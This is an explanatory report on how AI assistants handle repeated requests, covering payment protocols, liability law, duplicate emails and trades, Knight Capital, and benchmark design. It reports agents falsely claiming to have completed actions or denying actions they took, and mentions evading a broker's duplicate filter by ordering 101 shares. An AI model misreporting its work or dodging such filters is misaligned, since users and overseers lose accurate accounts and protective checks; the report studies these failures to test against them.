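Amazon (2022) later described another weakness of the buttons, in an account of how they led to a service called Smart Reorders. Customers still had to know how much they had left and remember to press the button. An assistant with only an order history has a similar limitation, because the history shows what the household bought but not how much is left.

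### One purchase under the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, built by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, identifies a purchase by its checkout session, the shop's record of one cart (Stripe, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*). The agent creates a session, updates it as the user changes their mind, and completes it with a payment.

The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page, each token is limited to one session and one shop, has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and currently allows only "one_time" use. A token for the 6:00 groceries therefore isn't valid for another cart, even at the same shop.

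The stable version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol from April 17, 2026 also requires an idempotency key for most calls that create or change something, according to SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a kit for shops that want to support the standard. Documentation for an earlier version lists the key as optional.

| What the agent sends at 6:05 | What the shop should do |
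|---|---|
| The same completion call with the same key | Return the first result |
| The same key with changed details | Return error 409 |
| The same key while the first call is running | Return an "in flight" error |
| A new key for a session already completed | Return error 409 |
| A new session with the same groceries | Treat it as another purchase |

OpenAI requires shops to demonstrate the first two rows before they go live, according to its *Agentic commerce in production*. The fourth row comes from the older checkout reference, where the same 409 error can also mean somebody cancelled the session. An agent that reads the 409 as "already bought" could leave the household without food, so it should retrieve the session and check its status.

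Only the last row matters if the assistant misreads the user, because a new session comes with its own valid key and token. In the original ChatGPT version, the user still has to click "Buy" to complete a session, as OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes, so a misread message produces an unwanted cart that the user can close.

### One purchase under AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards, now continues its development. AP2 uses signed approvals called mandates instead of a one-time token.

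Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs a description of the finished cart. A hash of that signed cart goes into two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, so neither is valid for a different cart. The signature must include a random element, which stops outsiders from guessing what is in the cart. It also gives two carts with identical groceries different hashes. AP2 therefore avoids the problem that arose when content hashes blocked Sara's second concert ticket, but its hash can't reveal an unwanted duplicate purchase either.

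If the user is present, they see the finished cart and approve it. Someone who approved $62 of groceries at 6:00 has a good chance of noticing another approval screen at 6:05.

If the user is away, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand that sets limits, and the agent signs the final mandates itself. In the documentation's example, the agent is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent could use one open mandate for two carts and end up with four tickets. AP2 forbids it from presenting another mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. A missing reply doesn't count as a rejection, so when a reply is lost the agent has to find out what happened, much as RetryBench's rule requires.

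Most of the enforcement is on the agent's side. AP2's *Security and privacy considerations* says that payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to. It does require that receipts be protected from tampering by the language model. AP2's *Implementation considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. That is a sensible place for the check, because otherwise preventing a second purchase would depend entirely on a model that may have lost track of the first.

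A user can also authorize repeat purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on how often an agent may use a payment mandate, how many times it may use it, and how much it may spend in total. The household could allow one order a week, up to 12 orders and $800 in total. A second order five minutes after the first would break the weekly limit, but one a week later would be allowed. A request to "get two more" would need separate approval.

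Read literally, the weekly limit counts from the last time the agent presented the mandate, whether or not the payment succeeded, so a declined card could delay the groceries by a week.

AP2 leaves the details of the shopping calls to other standards, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. According to Shopify's developer instructions, an agent using that protocol must send an idempotency key to complete or cancel a checkout.

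### How far agents use these standards

Many purchases that start with an assistant still end on a shop's own website. OpenAI narrowed its use of the Agentic Commerce Protocol to product discovery in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *How does agentic commerce work*. In its *Checkout API reference*, OpenAI now recommends sending users to the seller's site to pay, and offers payment inside ChatGPT only to selected partners as a beta. An agent that clicks through an ordinary website usually can't set an idempotency key, so it depends on whatever protection the shop has built against duplicate orders.

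There appears to be no well-attested public case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent buying a shopper the same thing twice. The nearest evidence is the bug reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, such as the repeated charges from n8n. The lack of cases is weak evidence about how often this happens, because shops have no reason to announce that they refunded a second order, and few agents have been able to pay without a person clicking the final button.

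### Who bears the loss in the United States

The answer depends on how the money moved and who made the mistake.

The main rule for business bank transfers is section 4A-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If a company's assistant tells the bank to send a supplier $20,000 and then repeats the order by mistake, the company normally has to cover both payments and ask the supplier to return the second.

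The loss shifts to the bank only if the company and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. The company must prove that it followed the procedure, and that the bank would have caught the duplicate if it had followed it too. The company then doesn't have to pay for the duplicate, and the bank can try to recover the money from the supplier under the law on mistaken payments.

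Once the bank reports the payment, the company must also take ordinary care to spot the mistake and report it within a reasonable time, which can't exceed 90 days. If it doesn't, it must cover any loss the delay caused the bank, up to the amount of the order.

An idempotency key could plausibly count as a security procedure if the bank and the company had agreed to use it to detect duplicate orders. But if the company's harness gave the second order a new key, the bank would follow the procedure and not detect the duplicate, so the company would bear the loss.

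Section 4A-205 usually doesn't cover a person paying Sara $200 from a personal account, because the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act governs most consumer transfers of that kind. That Act requires banks to investigate errors that customers report, including incorrect and unauthorized transfers. But if the user gave the assistant access to the account and the bank did exactly what the assistant asked, the bank has a good argument that it made no error.

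For purchases, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is more relevant. Nearly every state has adopted this model law. It lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's "electronic agent", which can be as simple as a shop's automated checkout. If a shopper accidentally orders two coffee machines, the shopper can undo the second order provided that:

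- the checkout gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake
- the shopper promptly tells the shop about it
- the shopper takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the shop says so
- the shopper hasn't used the goods or benefited from them

A confirmation page will often defeat the claim, and so will drinking the coffee. A shop can't remove this right through its terms.

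The rule fits a shopper's own error much better than an assistant's. If the shopper asked for one coffee machine and their assistant ordered two, the shopper made no error in dealing with the shop. The Act then leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the shopper's contract with the shop.

Some contracts already put this risk on the customer. Massar reports in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that the retailer Target's terms treat purchases by AI agents as "transactions authorized by you" and state that Target doesn't guarantee that outside AI tools will act as the customer intends. Under terms like these, the customer's best hope after a duplicate purchase is probably the ordinary returns policy.

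AP2's signed records could help settle some of these disputes. Two purchases under one open mandate for a single pair of shoes would suggest that the agent exceeded its authority. If the user approved both carts on screen, the records would suggest that the duplicate was deliberate. The protocol provides evidence, but payment networks and the law determine who pays.

Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, online shoppers can generally cancel a purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who made the mistake. They may have to pay the return postage. The right covers a second pair of shoes but not food that spoils quickly.

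### Cancelling the copy

If the assistant discovers that it has ordered the same groceries twice, it should first confirm that the shop accepted both orders, because cancelling the only successful one would leave the household without groceries. It should then cancel the duplicate by its order number, since "cancel the groceries" could remove either order or both.

The assistant should normally keep the original order, since the user has its receipt and may have planned around its delivery time. It should keep the second order instead if that one contains a correction, such as a new address. If the assistant isn't sure that the second order is unwanted, it should ask the user while there is still time to cancel.

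An agent can't always cancel a purchase through the protocol it used to buy. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's checkout reference, an agent can cancel an open session but not a completed one. Once the session is completed, the shop has to cancel or refund the order. According to OpenAI's guide, the shop is responsible for refunds and chargebacks (payments that a card company reverses) and should report changes in their status to ChatGPT.

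The assistant should ask for a refund to the original payment method. The checkout reference also allows store credit, but that would leave the user $62 short in their bank account because of a mistake they didn't make. If the groceries have already left the warehouse, the user may prefer to keep some of them and get a partial refund.

A lost reply can lead to a duplicate refund as well as a duplicate payment, so Shopify's API requires idempotency keys for refunds starting with version 2026-04. The assistant should save the refund in its own record, linked to the duplicate order's number, and keep it open until the shop confirms the refund.

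The user should hear about the mistake even if the assistant fixes it within minutes, because both charges may appear on their card for a while:

> I ordered your groceries twice by mistake. I've cancelled the second order, and the shop is refunding $62 to your card. The first order is still coming tomorrow at 10:00. You may see both charges until the refund arrives.

Without the last two sentences, a user who sees two charges might dispute the wrong one or cancel the order that is still on its way.

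## Messages and market trades

A shop can usually cancel or refund a duplicate order, but an assistant can't take back an email it has sent twice. If it buys the same shares twice, the user can sell the extra shares, but only at the market price at the time.

### How one email arrives twice

Mail servers were sending duplicates long before AI assistants existed. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, traced many of them to a gap at the end of SMTP, the procedure by which one mail server passes a message to another:

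1. The sending server transmits the text, then a line containing a single dot to mark the end.
2. The receiving server accepts the message and prepares to deliver it.
3. The connection fails, or the sending server stops waiting, before the receiving server's confirmation (code 250) gets through.
4. The sending server has no confirmation, so it later sends the whole message again.
5. The receiving server delivers both copies.

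Partridge suspected that this was the second most common cause of duplicate email on the internet, after loops in which servers keep forwarding a message to each other. The gap often lasted several minutes. Some receiving servers looked up every address on a mailing list before confirming, while some sending servers waited only a minute or two.

Partridge advised receiving servers to save the message to disk, confirm at once and do the slow work afterwards. Sending servers should wait at least five minutes for the confirmation, and ten minutes "would not be unreasonable". Both changes make duplicates rarer, but a connection can still fail in the very short gap that remains.

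### What a Message-ID can detect

Mail software normally gives each email an identifier called a Message-ID. If a server resends an email because the confirmation was lost, both copies have the same ID, so the recipient's software can discard one.

The IETF's *Sieve Email Filtering* (2014) defines a test called "duplicate" that lets a mail filter detect repeated messages. The filter compares each new message's ID with a list of IDs from messages it has already delivered. The test is mainly meant for people who receive a message twice because of mailing lists or redirected addresses.

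If the model writes the email again after a timeout, the mail software gives it a new ID, so the filter lets the second copy through even if every word is the same. The filter can compare other parts of the message instead, but comparing the text has the same weakness as a content hash, since this week's "Timesheets are due on Friday" matches last week's.

The harness should therefore treat the Message-ID like an idempotency key and reuse it for any retry, if the email service allows this. The protection is weaker than a bank's, because it works only if the recipient has a filter that checks for duplicate IDs. If the user deliberately resends a message, it needs a new ID, since such a filter might otherwise hide it.

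### Copies, reminders and corrections

Suppose the assistant has emailed a $900 invoice to a client, Maria Lopez. The user may have three different reasons to want another email about it:

| Second email | Situation | What Maria should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | She can't find the first one | The same invoice, with a note that it's a copy |
| Reminder | She has the invoice but hasn't paid | A short new email that mentions the first |
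| Correction | The invoice had a mistake in it | The new invoice, with a note of what changed and which one it replaces |

When resending Maria's invoice, the assistant should mark it as a copy and keep the same invoice number. Otherwise, she might mistake it for a second bill and pay $1,800.

Before sending a reminder, the assistant should check whether Maria has paid or replied since the user last looked. A reminder is a new request, as this report uses the term, because the user wants another email, even though they are still waiting for the same $900.

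A correction has to identify the mistake, as it does on the radio. If the assistant just sends a second invoice for $950, Maria has two invoices with different totals and can't tell which to pay.

### "Send it again"

A user who writes "send it again" believes the assistant has already sent the email. What the assistant should do depends on where that email went.

If Maria's mail server accepted the first email, she has probably told the user that she can't find it. The assistant can send a copy with a note, without asking first. Suppose an unwanted copy counts as 0.5 and a missing one as 5, on the scale where a question counts as 1. The limit from the earlier cost rule is then about 0.45, which is less than 1, so asking is never worthwhile. If the user only wanted to nudge Maria, the copy does that too. The assistant should ask before resending an email to 5,000 customers, because an unwanted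 copy would annoy all of them.

Maria may not have seen the email even though the server accepted it, because it may be in her spam folder. If she doesn't see a second copy either, the assistant should suggest another address or a phone call.

A bounce notice can arrive well after the assistant has told the user "Sent", so the assistant should look for one before sending anything. If the email bounced, Maria never received it, so the assistant should send the original invoice without calling it a copy. If the address was misspelled, the assistant has to correct it first.

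In the worst case, the email went to another contact, Maria Lopes, instead of Maria Lopez. If the assistant took "send it again" literally, it would send someone else's invoice to the wrong person a second time. The assistant should tell the user about the mistake and, once they agree, send the invoice to Maria Lopez. The user also has to decide whether to ask Maria Lopes to delete her copy, though they can't check that she has done it.

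### Two flags for a repeated order

Brokers, exchanges and fund managers send and receive orders using FIX, a shared format for trading messages. Each message has a sequence number, and an order inside it has its own order number. The FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* defines separate flags for two kinds of repetition.

The first is PossDupFlag, short for "possible duplicate". Suppose a broker receives message 5 and then message 7. It asks for message 6, and the sender resends it with the same number and the flag set. If the broker has already processed a message 6, it ignores the resent one. Otherwise, it processes the message normally. An old number without the flag is a serious error, and in most cases the broker should end the session.

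The second flag, PossResend, is for an order that the other side hasn't acknowledged. OnixS, which sells FIX software, says it is useful when an order has gone unanswered for so long that the user suspects it was never sent. The sender transmits the order again under a new sequence number, so the broker's trading software can't detect the repeat from sequence numbers. It has to check whether it already has an order with the same order number.

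A message can carry both flags, according to a reply in the forum thread *Simultaneous posseDup and possResend*, but only in unlikely circumstances. For example, a possible resend might get lost, and the sender would have to transmit it again.

| What the sender transmits | Sequence number | Order number | Flag | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message that may have got lost | Same | Same | PossDupFlag | Ignore it if it has processed that sequence number |
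| An order that nobody acknowledged | New | Same | PossResend | Check whether it already has that order |
| A further order for the same shares | New | New | None | Treat it as a new order |

Two firms can agree to replace PossResend with a permanent unique identifier, which is in effect an idempotency key. An assistant's harness can use an order number the same way with any broker that lets customers supply one.

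The FIX specification also lets a sender leave out an old order when the other side asks for missing messages, because the price may have moved. Cboe, which runs U.S. stock exchanges, gives its members similar advice. So a correct retry can still be a bad idea if it comes too late.

### A second "buy 100 shares"

Suppose the user writes "Buy 100 shares of Acme" at 10:00 and again at 10:02, when the price is about $50. The assistant first has to check the status of the 10:00 order:

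| First order at 10:02 | The user wants 100 in total | The user wants another 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | Do nothing | Order 100 |
| 60 shares filled, 40 still open | Leave the 40 open | Order 100, leaving 140 open |
| Pending, none filled | Leave it open | Order 100, leaving 200 open |
| Rejected | Fix the cause, then order 100 | Fix the cause, then order 200 |

Partly filled orders are the easiest to get wrong. A user who ordered 100 shares and sees only 60 in the account may repeat the request to get the rest. If the assistant orders another 40 while the original order is still open, both orders can fill, and the user ends up with 140 shares. The assistant should order 40 more only once the broker confirms that the rest of the first order has expired or been cancelled.

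If the assistant cancels a pending order and immediately places a replacement, the original can fill before the cancellation reaches the exchange, and the replacement then brings the total to 200. Here too, the assistant has to wait for the broker's confirmation, in this case that the order was cancelled, before placing the new one.

A rejection comes with a reason, such as too little money in the account. Sending the same order again will usually lead to the same rejection. If the user now wants 200 shares, the account needs about $10,000.

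Duplicate sales can be worse than duplicate purchases. If the user owns 100 shares and the assistant sells 100 twice, some accounts will let the second sale through and leave the user owing shares they don't have. The user's losses then grow for as long as the price rises.

### What a question costs while the price moves

If the first order has filled and the assistant can't tell what the user meant, it can ask. But the price may change before the user answers.

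Suppose Acme's share price is rising by 5 cents a minute on good news. If the user wants another 100 shares, they pay $15 more if they take three minutes to say so and $150 more if they take 30. If they were only checking on the first order, the delay costs nothing. With a 67% chance that they were only checking, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of the delay is about $5 for a three-minute reply and $50 for a 30-minute one, and the user also has the bother of answering the question.

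Prices don't usually move in one direction like this. Over a few minutes a share is about as likely to fall as to rise, so waiting mostly adds uncertainty. The typical size of a movement grows with the square root of the time. For a share with a volatility of 30% a year, which is fairly ordinary, it works out at these amounts on a $5,000 order:

| Time | Typical movement | On $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
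| 3 minutes | 0.17% | $8 |
| 30 minutes | 0.52% | $26 |
| 1 trading day | 1.9% | $94 |

The same table applies to an assistant that buys without asking. If the user didn't want the second 100 shares and notices them a day later, they have carried $5,000 of unwanted risk for a day. The shares may have gained value, but the user never agreed to the risk. A question that takes three minutes exposes the user to much less risk, so asking is usually better while the user is still looking at the screen.

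The question should include the price, and a limit on it:

> Your order for 100 shares of Acme filled at 10:01 at $50.00. Do you want to buy another 100? The price is now $50.10, and I won't pay more than $50.30 without checking with you.

A price limit lets the user say yes without worrying that the price will move in the next minute. If the user answers two hours later, the assistant should check the price again and ask again if it's above $50.30.

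### Rules against duplicate orders

In the United States, brokers with direct access to the markets also have to look for duplicates themselves, under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to reject orders with an excessive price or size, and orders "that indicate duplicative orders". The checks must run automatically before an order reaches the market.

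Some firms objected while the SEC was drafting the rule. One asked the SEC to drop the requirement or let brokers set reasonable standards based on what their customers do. Another feared that brokers would reject orders that weren't duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement but left the details to each broker, who should consider the type of customer, their trading patterns and their order history. Two identical orders within two minutes look odd from somebody who buys shares once a month but are routine from a program that splits a large purchase into hundreds of small ones.

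The SEC also wants credit limits to count orders as brokers enter them, before the trades go through, because exposure builds up quickly. An assistant should likewise count a pending order for 100 shares toward the 100 the user asked for, because the order may fill at any moment.

The comparable European rule requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to limit how many times a trading strategy can run automatically, rather than to look for matching orders (European Commission, 2016). When a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. UK law has the same wording, under *Resilience of Trading Systems*. If a firm set the limit at 50, a single duplicate would pass unnoticed, but a program stuck in a loop would stop after 50 runs.

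The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on these controls in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but firms should read it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. When a program splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects firms to check the running total against the original order to catch loops. ESMA also says traders shouldn't be able to get around a block by splitting the order.

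A broker can't see the user's conversation with the assistant, so its duplicate-order filter may reject a second order for 100 shares that the user really wants. The assistant could probably get past the filter by ordering 101 shares, but it should instead tell the user about the rejection and ask the broker to release the order.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already completed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

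Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in U.S.-listed shares. Its order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the market until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

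In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. An order with this flag ran the new code on the seven updated servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg's counter no longer worked, so it never recorded an order as complete.

The eighth server received 212 parent orders that morning and sent out millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes, these led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. It also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

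Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The purchasing agent described earlier made a similar mistake when it noted that a step was done and then did it again. In both cases an accurate record existed, but nothing required the part that acted to follow it.

FIX's flags probably wouldn't have helped Knight, because the router was creating new orders and wouldn't have marked them as repeats. A running total of shares ordered would have helped. The SEC criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An assistant's harness can apply such a control by adding up the shares ordered for one intent and blocking any order that would take the total past the intended 100, whatever the model writes.

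Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff left the router connected while they looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. An assistant that finds it has placed unexpected orders should stop placing more before it tries to work out why.

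### Undoing a trade and undoing a message

A user can offset a duplicate purchase by selling the extra shares. If buyers are offering $49.99 a share and sellers are asking $50.01, buying 100 shares and immediately selling them costs $2, plus any fees. A price change between the two trades would raise or lower that cost.

Knight paid far more, about 7 cents for every dollar of its unwanted positions. Its own orders had moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Somebody selling 100 shares of a large company wouldn't move the price like that.

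An assistant can't take back an email the way it can sell back what it bought. A second message can correct what Maria believes about the invoice, but she still has the first one. The best protection is for the harness to hold each email for a minute before sending it, show the user the full address, and let them cancel. A minute's delay harms few emails, but it exposes the user to price changes on a trade, so a routine delay makes less sense there.

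Speed matters more after a duplicate trade. As with duplicate groceries, the assistant should first confirm that both orders went through, then immediately tell the user and give the current price. Selling the extra shares is another trade, which may be taxed, and some users will prefer to keep them, so the assistant should sell only if the user says so.

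## Testing whether an assistant gets it right

A developer can test an assistant by sending it the same message after two different conversation histories, one where the message repeats an earlier request and one where it makes a new request. If both histories are clear, an assistant that responds the same way in both cases has got at least one wrong.

### One message after two histories

For the payments to Sara, the histories can differ by a few words:

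| Message at 10:00 | Message at 10:02 | Payments the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| "Sara bought me a concert ticket for $200. Pay Sara $200" | "Pay Sara $200" | 1 |
| "Sara bought me two concert tickets at $200 each, and I'll pay for them separately. Pay Sara $200" | "Pay Sara $200" | 2 |

In both tests, the bank pays Sara at 10:01 and the assistant tells the user. After the 10:02 message, the assistant should make no further payment in the first test and one more in the second. Both histories mention a ticket so that an assistant can't pass just by paying again whenever it sees the word.

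A third history leaves out the tickets, so nothing shows whether the user wants one payment or two. The developer runs this test twice, privately instructing the simulated user to want one payment in the first run and two in the second, so that it can answer if asked. The assistant sees the same text in both runs and should ask both times how many payments the user wants.

The test also needs cases where asking the user whether they meant to repeat a request would be a nuisance. The second ticket is one such case, because the user has already explained that two payments are coming. Another is when a user asks for a joke twice.

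### What to vary

The 10:02 message can repeat the earlier request verbatim, reword it, complain, or ask for "another $200". Language models can write many versions of each. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes prompts that make a simulated user react to a delay or a failure with one of three levels of anger. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a simulated user rephrases a refused question without complaining. The tone shouldn't reveal whether a request is new or repeated, so some new requests should be irritable and some repeated ones polite.

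The delays in a test should suit the task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) used delays averaging 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for fast-changing matters such as taxi dispatch, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for slow-changing ones such as baggage rules.

Tests can vary whether the first payment goes through, fails, stays pending or gets no reply. An assistant that never sends a second payment would not pass the test in which the first one failed and the user wants another.

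Changing the stakes can change the right answer even when the conversation stays the same. With the stakes used earlier, the assistant should ask whether an unclear second request is a repeat if it is for a payment, but never if it is for a coffee.

Four wordings, three delays, four outcomes and three levels of stakes make 144 combinations. Testing each combination with two histories makes 288 tests. The developer can drop combinations that make no sense, such as a request for a joke that is still pending at the bank.

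### Five measures

A useful score sheet has five lines:

- The duplicate rate is the share of tests in which an action takes effect more often than the user intended.
- The omission rate is the share in which an intended effect never happens.
- Unnecessary questions are the share of clear cases in which the assistant asks anyway.
- Missed questions are the share of unclear cases in which it acts or holds back without asking.
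- False reports of completion are the share of tests in which it claims to have done something that it hasn't.

Suppose a developer tests 100 matched pairs, each with one repeated request and one new request, and the first payment went through every time. The history is clear in 80 pairs and unclear in 20, and the simulated user answers every question correctly. The last row shows an invented assistant that makes some mistakes of each kind.

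| Assistant | Duplicates (100 re-asks) | Omissions (100 new requests) | Unnecessary questions (160 clear cases) | Missed questions (40 unclear cases) | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repeats an action | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always repeats it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 20 |
| Uses judgment | 2 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 79 |

An assistant that never repeats an action gets a perfect score for avoiding duplicates but fails every time a repeated request is a new one. Overall accuracy can also hide this failure. If 80% of the repeated requests in a company's logs are re-asks, that assistant scores 80% even though it never makes a second payment that somebody wanted.

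The developer can also add up the penalties. With the earlier values of 40 for a duplicate, 10 for an omission and 1 for a question, the total penalty is 1,000 for never repeating, 4,000 for always repeating and 200 for always asking. The assistant that uses judgment asks 46 questions, 12 of them unnecessary, and its total is 196, hardly better than always asking. If frequent questions wear users out and the penalty for each question is 3 instead of 1, the total rises to 600 for always asking and 288 for using judgment. So the case for judgment over constant asking depends heavily on how much the questions bother people.

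Testing an assistant on 100 repeated requests isn't enough to show that it is safe with payments. If it makes no duplicate payments in 100 independent tests, its true rate of duplicates could still be about 3%. Running each test once isn't enough either. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran each of 555 customer-service tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 16 systems, passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks per round, but only 78.2% in all three rounds.

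### Counting every effect

The final balance can't show whether the assistant made a duplicate payment. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and the assistant pays Sara $200 twice, notices, and gets one payment back. The balance ends at $800, as it would after a single payment. But before the refund it was $600, and a $700 rent payment would have failed.

The test should count every payment from the first message to the last, including those later reversed, as Li did in LIMBO. It shouldn't stop counting when the assistant says it has finished, because a late payment may still go through. LIMBO lets every outstanding call finish before it counts.

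Checks on the conversation are weaker still. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice, yet passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points caught the mistake, because the balance was 310 instead of 155. If the agent had reversed the second checkout and its points, that check would have passed too.

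The count of effects should also come from outside the assistant's own records. Xu kept it in a separate database. When Xu switched off the parts of the agent's software that recorded actions in its ledger, none of the 170 effects in one comparison had a completed entry there, so a test that relied on the ledger would have missed them.

### Checking what the assistant claims

LIMBO's agents usually reported success even after causing a duplicate. Agents can also report success when nothing has happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations by eight models, 1,730 of which had failed. In 616 of the failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent's last message claimed that it had completed an action.

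The share was 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the results. This suggests that letting users see the outcome may help, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

Asking another language model to spot these claims worked badly. Advani tested five models as judges, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Even with the full task description, they tended to treat a confident closing message as true. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a test that counts payments itself doesn't need a judge for this.

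The test has to match each payment the assistant claims to have made to a different payment in the records. If the assistant reuses the first ticket's idempotency key for the second ticket, the second $200 payment doesn't go through. The assistant may still report that it did, and a check that only looks for a $200 payment will pass because it finds the first one.

### Pairs in AgentAbstain

The best-developed test built from matched pairs, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures whether an agent knows when not to act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task, but a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools means that it should refuse or ask in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores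 0%, and one that acts at random can't score above 25% on average.

Software checks whether the agent took the action, and a language model judges whether its reply amounts to a refusal or a question. Checking the reply alone would have missed the 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should not have acted) in which the agent acted and then said it hadn't.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. They reached nearly the same score in different ways:

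| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

In a payment assistant, Gemini's mistakes would more often be duplicate payments, while Claude's would more often be missed payments. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the difference between the two kinds of mistake is more informative than the scores.

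AgentAbstain covers eight kinds of problems, including missing details, conflicting instructions and failed tools, but not repeated requests. Liu and colleagues also give refusing the same credit as asking, which would be too generous here. If the user might want to pay Sara for a second ticket, asking can still get her the money, while refusing leaves the user to try again. Their software checks that a required action happened, so an agent that did it twice could still pass.

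### Separating skill from recovery in UndoBench

An assistant may fail to make the second payment because it misread the user or because it can't work the payment tool. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by running every task twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment's faulty runs, the action went through but the confirmation got lost.

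Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of 2,880 normal runs, but only 39.0% of the runs with a fault. Counting only tasks that the agent had completed normally, they completed 46.7% of the runs with a fault. This is the fairest measure of recovery because it excludes a task that the agents failed in all 240 of its normal runs, which can't show how they deal with a lost reply.

When software resent a call up to three times after any error, 53.3% of the faulty runs produced a duplicate. This result mostly reflects the software's retry rule. In LIMBO, where the models decided whether to retry, frontier models almost never repeated an action after a lost reply.

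Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, two newer models. The table shows how many of the tasks that they could do normally they also completed with a fault:

| Fault and method | Completed |
|---|---|
| Call failed before it had any effect, simple retries | 78.4% |
| Confirmation lost, simple retries | 21.5% |
| Confirmation lost, keys where the service accepts them | 33.2% |
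| Confirmation lost, keys accepted by every service | 97.2% |

Only three of the 12 services in the third row recognized keys. The last row had no duplicates at all.

Those keys were hashes of the task and the call's content, so they would block Sara's second $200, as other content hashes would. An assistant could therefore score almost perfectly on UndoBench and still fail every new request in the worked table.

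Before testing the ambiguous message, the developer can do a normal run in which the user writes "Send Sara a second $200 for the other ticket". If the assistant fails at that, its failure on "Pay Sara $200" isn't evidence that it misread the user. The developer should still report the overall omission rate, because Sara is $200 short whatever the cause.

### What existing tests leave out

As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to send an assistant the same request after two different histories, one that makes it a repeat and one that makes it new, and then count the effects.

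The closest test is TicToc, a set of conversations that Cheng and colleagues built to check whether models take account of passing time. In one type of conversation, an action such as a booking succeeds, the user and the assistant talk about something else, and the user then makes the same request again. In another, the first attempt fails and the user repeats the request. Each of the 1,864 conversations comes with three different time gaps.

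People then judged whether the assistant should call a tool or answer directly. No model matched their judgments more than 65% of the time, even with a timestamp on every message. Guessing would match 50% of the time. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

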